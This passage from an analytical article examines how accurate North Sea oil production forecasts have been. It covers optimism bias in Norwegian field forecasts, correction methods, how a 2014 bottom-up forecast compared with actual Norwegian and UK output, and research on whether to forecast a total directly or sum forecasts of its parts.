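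Norway approved 85 oil and gas fields between 1995 and 2017, of which 56 had usable oil forecasts and enough production to compare with them. 69% of projects started late and 17% started early. The average delay was 202 days, about a fifth of the planned development time. To test the production forecasts separately from the schedules, the researchers shifted each forecast so that its first year matched the first year of actual production.

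They then compared cumulative output over the first four years. Production in those years matters most for a project's value, and later output often reflects investments outside the original plan. Some operators had given no valid P10 or P90, which left 32 fields for the main test.

| | Well-calibrated forecasts | Actual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Output below P10 | 10% | 59% |
| Output below the median | 50% | 84% |
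| Output below P90 | 90% | 90% |
| Output between P10 and P90 | 80% | 31% |

Output was below the median forecast in 27 of the 32 fields. It was below the P10 forecast in 19, when about three would be expected. Only 10 fields fell within the range meant to hold 80% of outcomes. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of the mean forecast. The shares were similar for periods of two to seven years, and there was no sign that forecasts for large fields were less biased.

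The way Bratvold and colleagues calculated the four-year ranges probably makes them narrower than the operators intended. They fitted a lognormal distribution to each year's mean and P10, then added the means and the variances. Adding variances treats the years as independent, but a reservoir that flows poorly in its second year will often flow poorly in its third. For four equal years, assuming independence makes the range half as wide as assuming perfect correlation would. The narrower range could raise the 59% and lower the 31%, but it has little effect on the 84% because the median stays close to the sum of the means.

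Nesvold and Bratvold later studied 71 fields that started between 1995 and 2020, using the operators' cumulative forecasts directly wherever they existed. After four calendar years, almost 70% of the fields had produced less than the mean forecast, about 40% were below P10 and about half were inside the forecast range. The operators did better than in the earlier results, partly because the sample is different, but their forecasts were still much too optimistic and their ranges much too narrow.

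Bad luck is a poor explanation. If each of the 32 fields had an independent 50% chance of falling below its median, the chance of 27 or more doing so would be about 1 in 18,000. Fields can share bad luck, which makes this many shortfalls more likely, but these fields were approved over 22 years, during which prices and technology varied widely. Bratvold and colleagues also argue that companies would have learned from the errors if they were honest accidents. They suggest that planners may focus on the details of their own project and overlook how similar projects turned out, or may exaggerate production to get the project approved.

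Part of the bias may have a less psychological cause. The researchers suspect that many operators submitted a "base case", the outcome they thought most likely, instead of a true mean. Pipes and processing equipment limit how far a field can exceed its plan but not how far it can fall short. This skews the outcomes, so the most likely result is higher than the mean.

The evidence that operators exaggerated on purpose is weaker. Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts were more optimistic when oil prices had been low about three years earlier, and they reasoned that a marginal project needs a higher forecast to win approval. But they compared prices with a smoothed curve of the shortfalls, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is, and the link was weak without the three-year lag. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold,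 2022) tested 16 possible predictors of a field's shortfall, including the oil price two years before the decision, field size, water depth, reservoir complexity and the number of appraisal wells. None of its statistical models predicted the shortfall better than the average did. With about 66 fields, the study could have missed a modest effect, but a forecaster can't avoid the bias by distrusting only one kind of field.

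### Why adding fields leaves the bias in place

If every field's forecast is too high by the same fraction, so is the sum. Let b be the average error of the field forecasts. The typical size of the total's error, measured as a root mean square, is then

√(b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N))

Suppose fields produce 20% less than forecast on average, with independent errors of 30% around that. The typical error is 36% for one field, 20.3% for 76 fields combined, and approaches 20% as the number of fields grows. Adding fields narrows the calculated range but leaves the average shortfall at 20%, so the outcome becomes more likely to fall outside the range. Running a million simulations instead of a thousand wouldn't help, because extra runs only reduce the noise from random sampling.

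This bias enters a bottom-up forecast through fields that have just started producing or are awaiting development, for which the operator's plan is often the best information available. The forecaster should still use the plan, but lower its production estimates for the early years. Curves fitted to declining fields don't have this bias because they use actual production.

Later output partly made up for the shortfall. Across the 55 fields whose start dates Bratvold and colleagues could align, average production was below the mean forecast in each of the first five years and above it from the sixth. By year 20, cumulative production was still slightly below the forecast. In the larger sample, cumulative production had caught up with the forecast by about year 10.

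Most of the fields that reached their expected total did so with extra wells or redevelopment that the original plan did not include, so we can't conclude that the original forecasts were wrong only about timing. By the tenth year, companies had also abandoned some of the disappointing fields, and the sample had shrunk from 71 to 37. Some oil that flowed slowly at first may have come out later, but the data can't separate it from the oil that the new investment added.

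Delay reduces the value of the oil even when it is eventually produced. Nesvold and Bratvold calculated that, at constant prices and a discount rate of 8.5% a year, the first four years of production were worth 31% less than forecast, or 24% less after removing the effect of late starts. A national forecast has to include late starts too. Two years after their planned start, fields had produced only about 60% of the mean forecast.

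### Correcting the forecasts

In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold and Bratvold tested three corrections. The simplest ignores the operator's production profile and uses the records of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields:

1. Rescale each old field's record so that its lifetime and its total production both equal one.
2. Average the 19 curves, giving more weight to fields close in size to the new one.
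3. Stretch the average curve to the lifetime expected for a field of that size, and scale it to the total volume that the operator expects.
4. Multiply the cumulative curve by 0.4 for the P10 and by 1.6 for the P90.

This is a reference class forecast, one based on how similar past projects turned out. The researchers call it a zero-skill forecast, which slightly understates the skill involved, because the third step relies on the operator's estimate of the total volume.

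The other two methods multiply the operator's forecast by factors calculated from past fields. One multiplies the operator's mean by three factors to get a corrected P10, mean and P90. The other multiplies the operator's P10, mean and P90 each by its own factor. In both, the factor for the mean makes past fields match their corrected forecasts on average, and the other two factors leave about 10% of past fields below the corrected P10 and about 10% above the corrected P90. The table shows the factors that apply to the operator's mean.

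| Production year | New P10 | New mean | New P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.68 |

If an operator expects a field to produce 10 million barrels in its first four years, the corrected mean is 7.9 million, with a P10 of 3.1 million and a P90 of 11.3 million. Most of the correction is on the low side. An alternative correction, which scales the operators' own percentiles, multiplies the P10 for year 4 by 0.42 and leaves the P90 almost unchanged.

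The two sets of factors were tested by repeatedly calculating them from nine-tenths of the fields and applying them to the remaining tenth. Both sets removed the average optimism and gave ranges of about the right width. The reference class forecast did nearly as well. On a score that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges, the operators' original forecasts did worse than the reference class forecast in every year from the second to the tenth. Using the operators' P10 and P90 gave no clear improvement over using the mean alone, so those percentiles seem to have contained little useful information.

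The corrections also worked when the researchers calculated them from small fields and applied them to large ones. They worked less well when calculated from fields that started between 1995 and 2013 and applied to fields that started from 2014 to 2020. The later fields still produced well below the corrected mean, and too many fell below the corrected P10. Random splits had hidden this problem because they put fields from the same years in both the test set and the set used to calculate the factors.

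The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, and all the new fields in a forecast share that uncertainty. The 90% interval for the mean's factor runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9 in years 2 to 5, and the results for recent fields suggest even lower values are possible. A simulation should draw this factor once per run and apply it to every new field. If it drew a separate factor for each field, high and low values would cancel, and the range for the total would again be too narrow.

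## How the North Sea forecasts turned out

Fiévet and colleagues tested their complete method once before publishing it, using only data up to 2008. Production since 2014 is a harder test, because they couldn't have known the outcome when they chose their formulas and sorted their fields.

### The test on data up to 2008

The preprint's figures for this test appear to have the same unit error as its forecasts to 2030, so they also need multiplying by 30.4. As printed, they put Norway's production at 133 million barrels over six years, or about 61,000 a day. Official figures in the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Petroleum production* (2014) imply 491 million standard cubic metres (Sm3), or about 3.1 billion barrels, for 2009 to 2013 alone. After conversion, the preprint's six-year figure is 4.04 billion barrels. Subtracting the official total would leave 2.6 million barrels a day for 2008,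 which looks somewhat high, so the test may have covered slightly more than six calendar years.

| 2008 to 2014, billion barrels | Actual | Bottom-up forecast | Aggregate fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4.04 | 3.95 (2% too low) | 3.28 (19% too low) |
| UK | 2.40 | 2.28 (5% too low) | 2.01 (16% too low) |

Norway's output stayed within one standard deviation of the bottom-up forecast throughout the six years, but moved outside the same range around the aggregate fit. The bottom-up range for the UK was much wider, because the number and output of later fields were so uncertain. Fiévet and colleagues acknowledge that their method did only slightly better than the aggregate fit for the UK when the ranges are taken into account.

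They also extended both 2008 forecasts to 2030 and compared the part after 2014 with new forecasts from the full data.

| Forecast for 2014 to 2030, billion barrels | From data to 2008 | From data to 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, aggregate fit | 0.76 | 3.95 | 5.2 times as high |
| Norway, bottom-up | 5.20 | 5.7 | 10% higher |
| UK, aggregate fit | 0.76 | 1.79 | 2.4 times as high |
| UK, bottom-up | 2.77 | 3.0 | 8% higher |

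The first row implies that the aggregate fit had a decline rate that kept rising, as a logistic curve does. The fit's forecasts from the 2008 data work out at an average of 1.5 million barrels a day in Norway up to 2014, and only 0.13 million over the next 16 years. A constant decline rate could produce both averages only if output started at about 3.1 million barrels a day and fell continuously at 28% a year. But Norwegian output was already below 3.1 million in 2005, when it averaged 2.78 million according to *North Sea Oil Production and its Relationship to Global Oil Production* (Blanchard, 2006). Actual output fell more slowly than the fitted curve, and six more years of data multiplied the forecast by five.

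The bottom-up forecast was far more stable, which is useful to anyone who has to plan around it. But stability doesn't make a forecast accurate, because a forecast of the same number every year would be perfectly stable even if the number were wrong.

The test also used only one cut-off date and two neighbouring countries. Both sell oil at the world price, and many of the same companies work in both, so the UK result is not really a second independent test. Six years is also a short time in which to judge the simulation of later fields. Fields usually take longer than that to go from discovery to production, so most of the oil produced between 2008 and 2014 probably came from fields found before 2008. The test is therefore a better check on the decline curves than on the discovery model.

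### The path implied by the 2014 forecast

With data up to January 2014, Fiévet and colleagues forecast 5.7 ± 0.3 billion barrels for Norway and 3.0 ± 0.3 billion for the UK by 2030, which is 45% and 66% above the aggregate fits. The preprint doesn't list the output expected in each year. It does project oil imports on the assumption that consumption stays constant, and subtracting those imports from consumption gives approximate production:

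| Million barrels a day | 2014 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| UK | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The paper concluded that the European Union's imports from Norway, then 11% of its total oil imports, would vanish. It also calculated that the EU and Norway together would need another 1.3 million barrels a day from elsewhere by 2030.

These forecasts should be compared with production of crude oil alone. Official statistics often combine crude with natural gas liquids (light hydrocarbons such as propane, which processing plants separate from gas) and condensate, a very light oil that comes up with gas. But the forecast for Norway starts at 1.45 million barrels a day, which almost exactly matches official output of crude alone in 2013, 1.46 million. Including the other liquids would raise Norwegian output in 2025 by 11% and make the forecast look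 worse.

### Norwegian output since 2014

Norwegian oil production had fallen steadily since 2001 but rose in 2014, the first year of the forecast. It reached 90.8 million Sm3 in 2015, up from 87.7 million in 2014, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Petroleum production* (2016).

Output was higher still in the 2020s. Enerdata's *Norway’s oil output declined by 5% in 2022 to 1.68 mb/d* puts 2022 at about 97.5 million Sm3, which implies about 102.6 million in 2021. The total for 2023 was 104.1 million, according to official figures republished by GAPP, an Argentine industry group, in *Norway’s oil & gas output goes up* (2024). The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Production figures December 2025* (2026) gives a preliminary 106.8 million for 2025, which the Directorate describes as the highest since 2009.

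A running total shows roughly when Norway passed the forecast. For the five years from 2016 to 2020, the estimate below uses the directorate's January 2016 forecast of 420 million Sm3 instead of actual figures.

| Period | Oil, million Sm3 | Running total, billion barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 178.5 | 1.12 |
| 2016–2020 (forecast) | 420 | 3.76 |
| 2021 | 102.6 | 4.41 |
| 2022 | 97.5 | 5.02 |
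| 2023 | 104.1 | 5.68 |

On this estimate, by the first days of 2024 Norway had produced all 5.7 billion barrels forecast for 2014 to 2030. If output from 2016 to 2020 was 10% higher than 420 million Sm3, Norway reached that total in August 2023, and if it was 10% lower, in about June 2024. Norway produced the forecast amount about six years early, or seven if "until 2030" includes 2030 itself.

By the end of 2025 the running total was about 7.0 billion barrels, with 2024 estimated as the average of 2023 and 2025. That is already more than four of the study's standard deviations above its forecast for the whole period.

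The gap will widen. OE Digital's *Norway Sees Long-Term Oil, Gas Decline Despite Short-Term Stability* (2026) reports the regulator's forecast that combined oil and gas output will be near 4.1 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2026, stay level until 2027 and fall to just under 3.5 million in 2030. If oil keeps its share of the total, Norway will have produced about 9.6 billion barrels of oil from 2014 through 2029, two-thirds more than the earlier forecast.

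The aggregate fit did even worse than the field-by-field forecast. Norway's production passed the fit's total of 3.95 billion barrels in about 2021. Fiévet and colleagues were right that the aggregate curve was too low, but their own forecast also missed by a wide margin.

### Johan Sverdrup

Johan Sverdrup, a single field, accounts for much of the Norwegian error. Explorers found it in 2010, the Norwegian parliament dealt with the first development plan in 2015, and production started in October 2019. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *JOHAN SVERDRUP* estimates the field's original recoverable oil at 392 million Sm3, or about 2.5 billion barrels. That equals more than 40% of the study's forecast for the whole country.

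The field had produced 210 million Sm3 (1.32 billion barrels) by the end of 2025. A second phase of development started up in 2022, and output rose from 29.2 million Sm3 that year to 41.3 million in 2023. In 2025 the field supplied close to 40% of Norway's oil.

The study had no way to include an undeveloped field of known size, although its simulation allowed for a few later giant fields. We can subtract this one field's output from the national total to see how much of the forecast error was due to it. The last column of the table gives values interpolated between the points on the forecast path.

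| Million barrels a day | All Norwegian fields | Without Johan Sverdrup | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 2015 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| 2021 | 1.77 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| 2022 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 2023 | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 2025 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.70 |

The forecast was too low even without Johan Sverdrup. The other fields produced about 5.7 billion barrels between the start of 2014 and the end of 2025, which equals the forecast for the full period to 2030. The forecast for the period to the end of 2025 was only about 4.6 billion. Johan Sverdrup therefore accounts for a little over half of the forecast's 2.4-billion-barrel shortfall by that date.

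This comparison favors the forecast because it removes the largest new field from the actual total but leaves the allowance for later giants in the forecast. A strict comparison would remove that allowance too, putting the forecast further below what the other fields produced.

Part of the remaining error comes from other new fields. Johan Castberg in the Barents Sea started producing in March 2025 and reached its plateau that summer, which helps explain why output without Johan Sverdrup rose after 2023. But Castberg can't explain the error in earlier years, since output without Johan Sverdrup was already about 32% above the forecast path in 2023.

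The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate reported that several fields already in operation also produced substantially more in 2015 than it had assumed. It attributed that year's rise in output mainly to fewer interruptions on platforms and to companies drilling new production wells faster than planned. Curves fitted to earlier production could not anticipate the faster drilling.

We can't tell from these totals how much of the error came from the decline curves and how much from the simulation of later fields. Separating the two would require comparing the study's forecast for each existing field with that field's later output. Fiévet and colleagues, or anyone else with their fitted curves, could do this using the public field data.

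### UK output since 2014

The UK also produced more than forecast, but for a different reason. Its crude output averaged 0.77 million barrels a day in 2021, 0.71 million in 2022, 0.63 million in 2023 and 0.56 million in 2024, according to data from the regulator, the North Sea Transition Authority, reported in Rigzone's *NSTA Expects UK Crude Oil Output to Continue Dropping in 2025* (2025). The total for the four years is about 0.98 billion barrels.

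The UK very likely produced at least 3.0 billion barrels by the end of 2024. To have produced less, it would have had to average under 0.79 million barrels a day from 2014 to 2020, but the study's starting level was about 0.8 million and production then rose. *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026), a UK government publication, gives primary oil production, which includes natural gas liquids, as 53.6 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2020 and 36.5 million in 2023. If crude production changed in the same proportion, the UK produced about 0.93 million barrels of crude a day in 2020.

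If UK output rose in a straight line from 0.8 million barrels a day in 2014 to 0.93 million in 2020, the running total passed 3.0 billion barrels around January 2024. Output may well have been above that line in the later years, because combined oil and gas production was still rising up to 2019. In that case the total passed 3.0 billion in 2023. The straight-line estimate gives a total of about 3.4 billion by the end of 2025.

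Most of the error came from the middle of the period. In 2020 the UK produced about 50% more than the 0.6 million barrels a day in the forecast. Crude output then fell by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2024, which closed most of the gap. By 2024 actual output was 0.56 million barrels a day, compared with about 0.52 million on the forecast path.

Production rose as projects approved at high oil prices started up, and declined faster after investment fell. Data up to early 2014 could not show either change. A smooth curve through the whole period misses both, even if it ends near the right level.

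The study's forecast of 0.4 million barrels a day for 2030 may even turn out to be too high. The projections that Rigzone reported in 2025 put UK crude at 0.37 million barrels a day in 2030. Cran-McGreehin, in *Around 90% of UK North Sea oil and gas ‘already drained dry’*, uses the regulator's February 2026 projections, in which the combined output of crude and natural gas liquids falls between 2025 and 2030 by 37% with new drilling and by 52% without it. Applied to 2025 crude output of about 0.53 million barrels a day, those percentages give roughly 0.33 and 0.25 million in 2030.

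Even if the forecast is close for the final year, its total will be too low. With the 2025 projections added for the years up to the end of 2029, UK production since 2014 comes to about 4.0 billion barrels, which is a third, and more than three standard deviations, above the forecast.

### A forecast of no change

A forecaster who assumed in January 2014 that output would stay at its current level would have done better than either of the study's methods, even though that assumption is much cruder.

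| 2014 to 2025, billion barrels | Norway | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, estimated | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| No change | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Bottom-up forecast, from the implied path | 4.6 | 2.8 |

The UK figure in the last row is probably a little too high, because the path comes from heavily rounded numbers. The no-change forecast was about 9% too low for Norway and within a few percent for the UK.

Assuming "no change" happened to work from 2014 because new projects in both countries offset the decline of older fields for several years. It isn't a good general method for a depleting resource. Norwegian output peaked at about 3.3 million barrels a day in 2001 and had fallen to 1.46 million by 2013. A "no change" forecast made in 2001 would have been too high for more than 20 years.

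Both of the study's methods assumed that output would decline, and it did decline between 2008 and 2014. The 2008 test could therefore show which method got the speed of decline right, but not whether either could predict a recovery.

### The Norwegian regulator's forecasts

In January 2014, the month the study's data ended, Norway's regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, forecast that oil production would stop declining that year. It used information that companies had reported about their fields and plans. It expected output to stay between 85.5 and 87.0 million Sm3 a year from 2014 to 2018, for a total of 432 million. The study's path implies about 377 million over the same five years.

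The regulator's forecast was closer than the study's over the first two years. It gave 172 million Sm3 for 2014 and 2015 together, 4% less than the actual 178.5 million. The study's path gives about 164 million, 8% too low. Fields in operation or approved for development made up 91% of the volume in the regulator's five-year forecast, so it relied very little on guesses about future discoveries.

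A year later, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Petroleum production* (2015) forecast 422 million Sm3 for 2015 to 2019. Oil had become much cheaper by the time the forecast was published, and the directorate warned that its assumptions dated from the previous autumn. Lower prices, if they lasted, would probably reduce activity and production. Yet output in 2015 was 5% higher than forecast. Actual production for 2015 plus the directorate's January 2016 forecasts for 2016 to 2019 comes to 429 million Sm3, slightly more than the original forecast despite the fall in price.

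The regulator's forecasts for the coming year have generally been close:

| Year | Actual oil output compared with the regulator's forecast |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.6% lower |
| 2014 | 2.7% higher |
| 2015 | 5% higher |
| 2023 | 0.5% lower |
| 2025 | 4.6% higher |
| First quarter of 2026 | 6.1% higher |

(The figure for early 2026 comes from the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Production figures March 2026* (2026).)

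Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting 16 years ahead, so this record isn't directly comparable with the study's. Its larger errors are all in the same direction, which suggests that the regulator has lately been a little too cautious.

The 2015 result also shows that a forecast can get the total about right despite large errors for individual groups of fields. Fields due to start that year produced less than half of what companies had forecast the previous autumn, mainly because they started late. Existing fields more than made up for this. Similarly, in 2014 new fields started somewhat late, but drilling on established fields went better than expected. Operators' optimism about new fields partly offset the regulator's caution about old ones. This could fail to happen in a year when many large fields are due to start.

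The regulator also gave much wider percentage ranges for single years than the study gave for its 16-year total. The regulator's ranges, which are meant to be 80% intervals (P10 to P90), were ±18% for 2014 and ±12% for 2015. The study's ±0.3 billion barrels for Norway is one standard deviation, which corresponds to an 80% interval of about ±7% if the errors are normally distributed.

The regulator's ranges for one year ahead look too wide. The errors in 2014 and 2015 were less than half the stated margins. Two years are too few to establish this, but the small errors in the other years suggest the same. The study's range is too narrow, which is a more serious fault, partly because it treats the errors of different fields as independent.

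Information from field operators didn't always lead to good forecasts. In the late 1990s, Oil & Gas Journal's *Plan to sustain Norway's oil flow detailed* reported a speaker's expectation that Norwegian production would plateau at 3.8 million barrels a day around 2000 and begin to decline in about 2006. The speaker added that forecasts kept increasing because technology was improving. Crude production actually peaked in 2001 at 3.3 million barrels a day, and the decline started about five years earlier than forecast. Natural gas liquids may explain some of the difference in volume, but they made up only about 150,000 barrels a day in 1997.

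### A field-based forecast from 1999

Roger Blanchard, a chemistry teacher at Lake Superior State University, made a better forecast from public data. He looked at how quickly the large fields were declining and which new ones were due to start, and concluded in a 1999 paper that output in both countries was about to peak. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected the peaks to be higher and to come several years later.

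| | Blanchard | EIA | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK peak | 1999, at 2.7 million barrels a day | 2006, at 3.3 million | 1999, at 2.68 million |
| Norway peak | 2001, at 3.2 million | 2005, at 3.9 million | 2001, at 3.30 million |

By 2005, UK output had fallen to 1.65 million barrels a day, half the level the EIA had forecast for the following year. Norway produced 2.78 million, so the EIA's forecast for that year was 40% too high.

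The UK forecast was less impressive than it looks in the table, because Blanchard made it just before 1999 or during it. The Norwegian peak was still a couple of years away, so predicting it required more foresight.

Blanchard explained the reasoning in Resilience's *A look back at North Sea oil production projections* (2011). By the late 1990s, most fields that had produced more than 50,000 barrels a day and had been running for over four years were declining, typically by 10% a year or more. Too few large fields were due to start producing after 1999 to offset these declines. The calculation did not require an estimate of the ultimately recoverable total or a curve for the region.

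Blanchard reports that output from three of Norway's biggest fields had declined by an average of 12.1% a year since 1992 at Statfjord, 13.5% since 1994 at Gullfaks and 11.9% since 1994 at Oseberg. With declines like these, a country needs a steady supply of large new fields to keep its output from falling. Blanchard thought the EIA had ignored field data and relied on optimistic geological estimates of how much oil remained.

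The EIA lowered its forecasts over the next few years. In 2001 it still expected North Sea production to peak in 2006 at almost 6.6 million barrels a day, and Norwegian production to peak in 2004 at about 3.7 million, according to Resilience's *Revisiting International Energy Outlook 2001* (2005). In 2003 it forecast a Norwegian peak of 3.4 million in 2004, followed by a gradual decline to 2.5 million in 2025.

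Blanchard cited that last figure as unusually high. Norway produced 1.84 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, or about 2.05 million with natural gas liquids and condensate. The EIA's figure was too high by between 22% and 36%, depending on whether it included those liquids. It was still closer than the 0.70 million implied by the 2014 study, which had 11 more years of data and used every field's record. The EIA's figure was closer largely by luck, since Norwegian output had dropped to 1.46 million barrels a day by 2013, far below any gradual decline from 3.4 to 2.5 million, and recovered only because of large new developments.

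Blanchard's method also worked less well for forecasts that extended beyond the fields already scheduled. In the 2011 article, Blanchard repeated a prediction that deepwater Gulf of Mexico oil output would peak around 2010, because only two significant fields were due to start between 2011 and 2013. Production from the whole US part of the Gulf had reached 1.73 million barrels a day in the second half of 2009. In 2022 it was still about 1.7 million, judging from the official forecast for that year and its reported error. Companies had started production from fields that were not on the schedule in 2011.

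## When field-level detail improves a forecast

More field-level detail doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In 1999 Blanchard correctly forecast Norway's peak from the records of a few large fields, but in 2014 Fiévet and colleagues had the record of every field and missed the recovery in the country's production. Since at least the 1950s, economists have also had to choose between forecasting a total directly and adding up forecasts of its parts, for totals such as employment, inflation and GDP. They have far more past forecasts to check than petroleum forecasters do.

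### Forecasting a total from its parts

If forecasters know the process that generates the data, adding up forecasts of the parts should in theory be more accurate than forecasting the total directly. The parts contain at least as much information as the total, and their errors partly cancel. *Weigh(t)ing the basket* (Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol, 2020) traces this argument to Theil in 1954. But forecasters normally have to estimate the process, and Lütkepohl showed in 1987 that either method can then be more accurate.

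Grunfeld and Griliches had made a similar point in *Is aggregation necessarily bad?* (1960). They argued that economists seldom know enough about individual firms to write a correct equation for each one, so a single equation for the total may predict better. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, quotes Robert Solow as saying that this went against "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession", its belief in disaggregation.

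Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, divide the error in a forecast of a total into three components. Estimation error comes from fitting equations to limited data. Heterogeneity bias comes from treating parts that behave differently as if they were alike. The third component comes from shocks that no method could have predicted. Separate equations for the parts avoid heterogeneity bias, but the forecaster has more to estimate and less data for each equation.

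Pooling is a compromise in which the forecaster fits one equation to the records of all the parts together. In Babii and colleagues' theory, a pooled equation always forecasts better than one fitted to the total, and better than separate equations unless the parts differ a lot. The proof assumes that the parts are independent, which oil fields are not.

The evidence that detail improves a forecast is mixed. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, studied employment in 40 British industries. A single equation for the total scored slightly better on their criterion for manufacturing alone, but separate equations scored much better for all industries. A likely reason is that manufacturers resemble one another more than they resemble banks or farms.

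Babii and colleagues tested their theory on GDP growth in the 19 countries that then used the euro. Contrary to the theory, the pooled models did worse than a model of the euro area as a whole before the pandemic, though they did better when the data included the pandemic. Separate country models beat the euro-area model in both periods, provided the researchers chose suitable weights for combining the countries.

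Chalmovianský and colleagues compared forecasting total euro-area inflation directly with combining forecasts of its components, over 56 forecasting rounds between 2005 and 2019. The central forecasts were about equally accurate, but the direct method gave better probabilities for the range of outcomes. Forecasting the components helped mainly at very short horizons in individual countries. Separate models for each component did worse than one joint model because they ignored how the components move together. Most bottom-up oil forecasts have the same weakness, since they fit each field separately.

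### When differences between fields are worth measuring

For declining fields, the choice depends largely on how much the true decline rates differ and how accurately the forecaster can measure them.

Suppose a region has many fields with equal initial output, whose continuous decline rates average 10% a year. Half decline faster than the average by h, and half decline more slowly by h. The production records are noisy, so each measured rate is equally likely to be too high or too low by m. These errors are independent and nearly cancel in the total, so the forecaster knows that the region initially declines at 10%.

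After t years, as a share of starting output:

- actual output is e^(−0.1t) × cosh(ht)
- an exponential fitted to the total gives e^(−0.1t)
- the sum of the field forecasts is e^(−0.1t) × cosh(ht) × cosh(mt)

Here cosh(x), the average of e^x and e^(−x), equals 1 when x is zero and is larger otherwise. The single exponential is therefore too low, because it leaves out the real differences between fields, which raise late output. The sum is too high because measurement errors make the measured rates more spread out than the true ones, which raises the forecast but not the actual output. Adding more fields doesn't remove this excess, since it is the average effect of the errors.

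The table shows output in year 20:

| True differences, h | Measurement errors, m | Actual | Single exponential | Sum of field forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 points | 20.9% | 13.5% (35% too low) | 22.6% (8% too high) |
| 2 points | 2 points | 14.6% | 13.5% (7% too low) | 15.8% (8% too high) |
| 2 points | 5 points | 14.6% | 13.5% (7% too low) | 22.6% (54% too high) |

Field data improve the forecast when the true differences are larger than the measurement errors, and make it worse when they are smaller.

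The error in a field's fitted decline rate shrinks quickly as the production record gets longer. If annual output varies randomly by about 10% around a steady exponential decline, the typical error is 7 percentage points with three years of data, 3 points with five years and 1 point with ten. The IEA's average decline rates for supergiant and small fields lie about 4.5 points either side of their midpoint. With differences of that size, three years of data would be too few and five would probably be enough. Disturbances such as a long shutdown can affect output for several years in a row, and the forecaster then needs a longer record.

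Forecasters can also correct for the noise by moving each measured rate towards the average. The best simple correction keeps the fraction h²/(h² + m²) of the measured difference from the average. That fraction is 86% in the first row of the table and 14% in the last, where a field that seems to decline 5 points faster than average would get a rate only 0.7 points above average. The forecaster still has to allow for the remaining uncertainty in each rate. Fiévet and colleagues did something similar when they gave irregular fields the average time scale of the regular ones.

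### Using both kinds of forecast

Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, propose adding information about the parts to a model of the total, instead of forecasting each part and summing the results. Their simulations and a test on US inflation supported this approach.

For a declining region, field records could improve a forecast by supplying the variance of the fields' decline rates. The variance and average of those rates together give the Arps constant b for total production. That constant is hard to estimate directly from noisy totals.

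Another approach is to make both forecasts and adjust them until they agree, which statisticians call forecast reconciliation. Suppose a direct forecast of a total is 100, while forecasts of its two parts are 60 and 55, which add up to 115. The simplest rule spreads the difference of 15 equally over the three forecasts, so the total rises to 105 and the parts fall to 55 and 50. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) works through this rule for a total with two parts. The new total is a weighted average, with a weight of two-thirds on the direct forecast and one-third on the sum of the parts.

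This rule would work badly for a country with 76 fields. It treats every forecast as equally uncertain in barrels, so it would give the direct forecast of the country's total 76/77 of the weight, even though a small field's error is normally far smaller than a country's. The more advanced minimum-trace method estimates the weights from past errors. Li (2026) proves in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* that this method amounts to taking the best weighted average of several forecasts for each part, some of which come from subtracting forecasts of the other parts from the forecast total.

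In a simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, reconciliation helped mostly by sharing information that only one forecast contained, rather than by making the forecasts add up. They simulated a total and two parts that all depended on a hidden common factor, and made 10,000 one-step forecasts. When each forecast used only its own series' history, the mean squared errors of the three forecasts summed to 8.60. The minimum-trace method lowered this to 8.57, and a new method designed to combine information lowered it to 8.48. When the forecast for one part also had advance knowledge of the hidden factor, the sum was 7.78 before reconciliation, 4.34 with the minimum-trace method and 3.95 with the new one.

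The same applies to the 2014 forecasts for Norway. Both were too low, but the aggregate fit was further off, so any weighted average would have been less accurate than the bottom-up forecast alone. Information that neither forecast contained, such as the expected size and start date of the Johan Sverdrup field, would have helped much more.

### The dispute over detailed oil models

In their 2014 review of nine bottom-up oil models, Jakobsson and colleagues concluded that the models' high level of detail had questionable value for accuracy, but they thought it was very useful for finding where the uncertainty lies and for raising new research questions.

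Brandt similarly concluded in 2009 that detailed models have an advantage for about three to five years, when most new production comes from projects companies have already announced. Beyond that, the forecaster has to make so many assumptions about discoveries and improvements to old fields that Brandt calls the models "brittle". Companies also carry out small projects at tens of thousands of fields when prices rise, and no database can include them all.

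Forecasters with field data have often disagreed with one another or changed their minds. Colin Campbell had access to a detailed field database, yet his estimate of the world's ultimately recoverable oil rose from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. Two consultancies, PFC Energy and Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), both built bottom-up models of world supply, but PFC forecast an early peak and CERA was comparatively optimistic. These differences must come largely from the modellers' assumptions, although the databases may also have differed.

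Brandt presents the three-to-five-year limit as a judgement, and found no published tests comparing the accuracy of broad types of oil model. The later back-test for Norway and the UK was a small test of this kind, and it favoured the bottom-up method.

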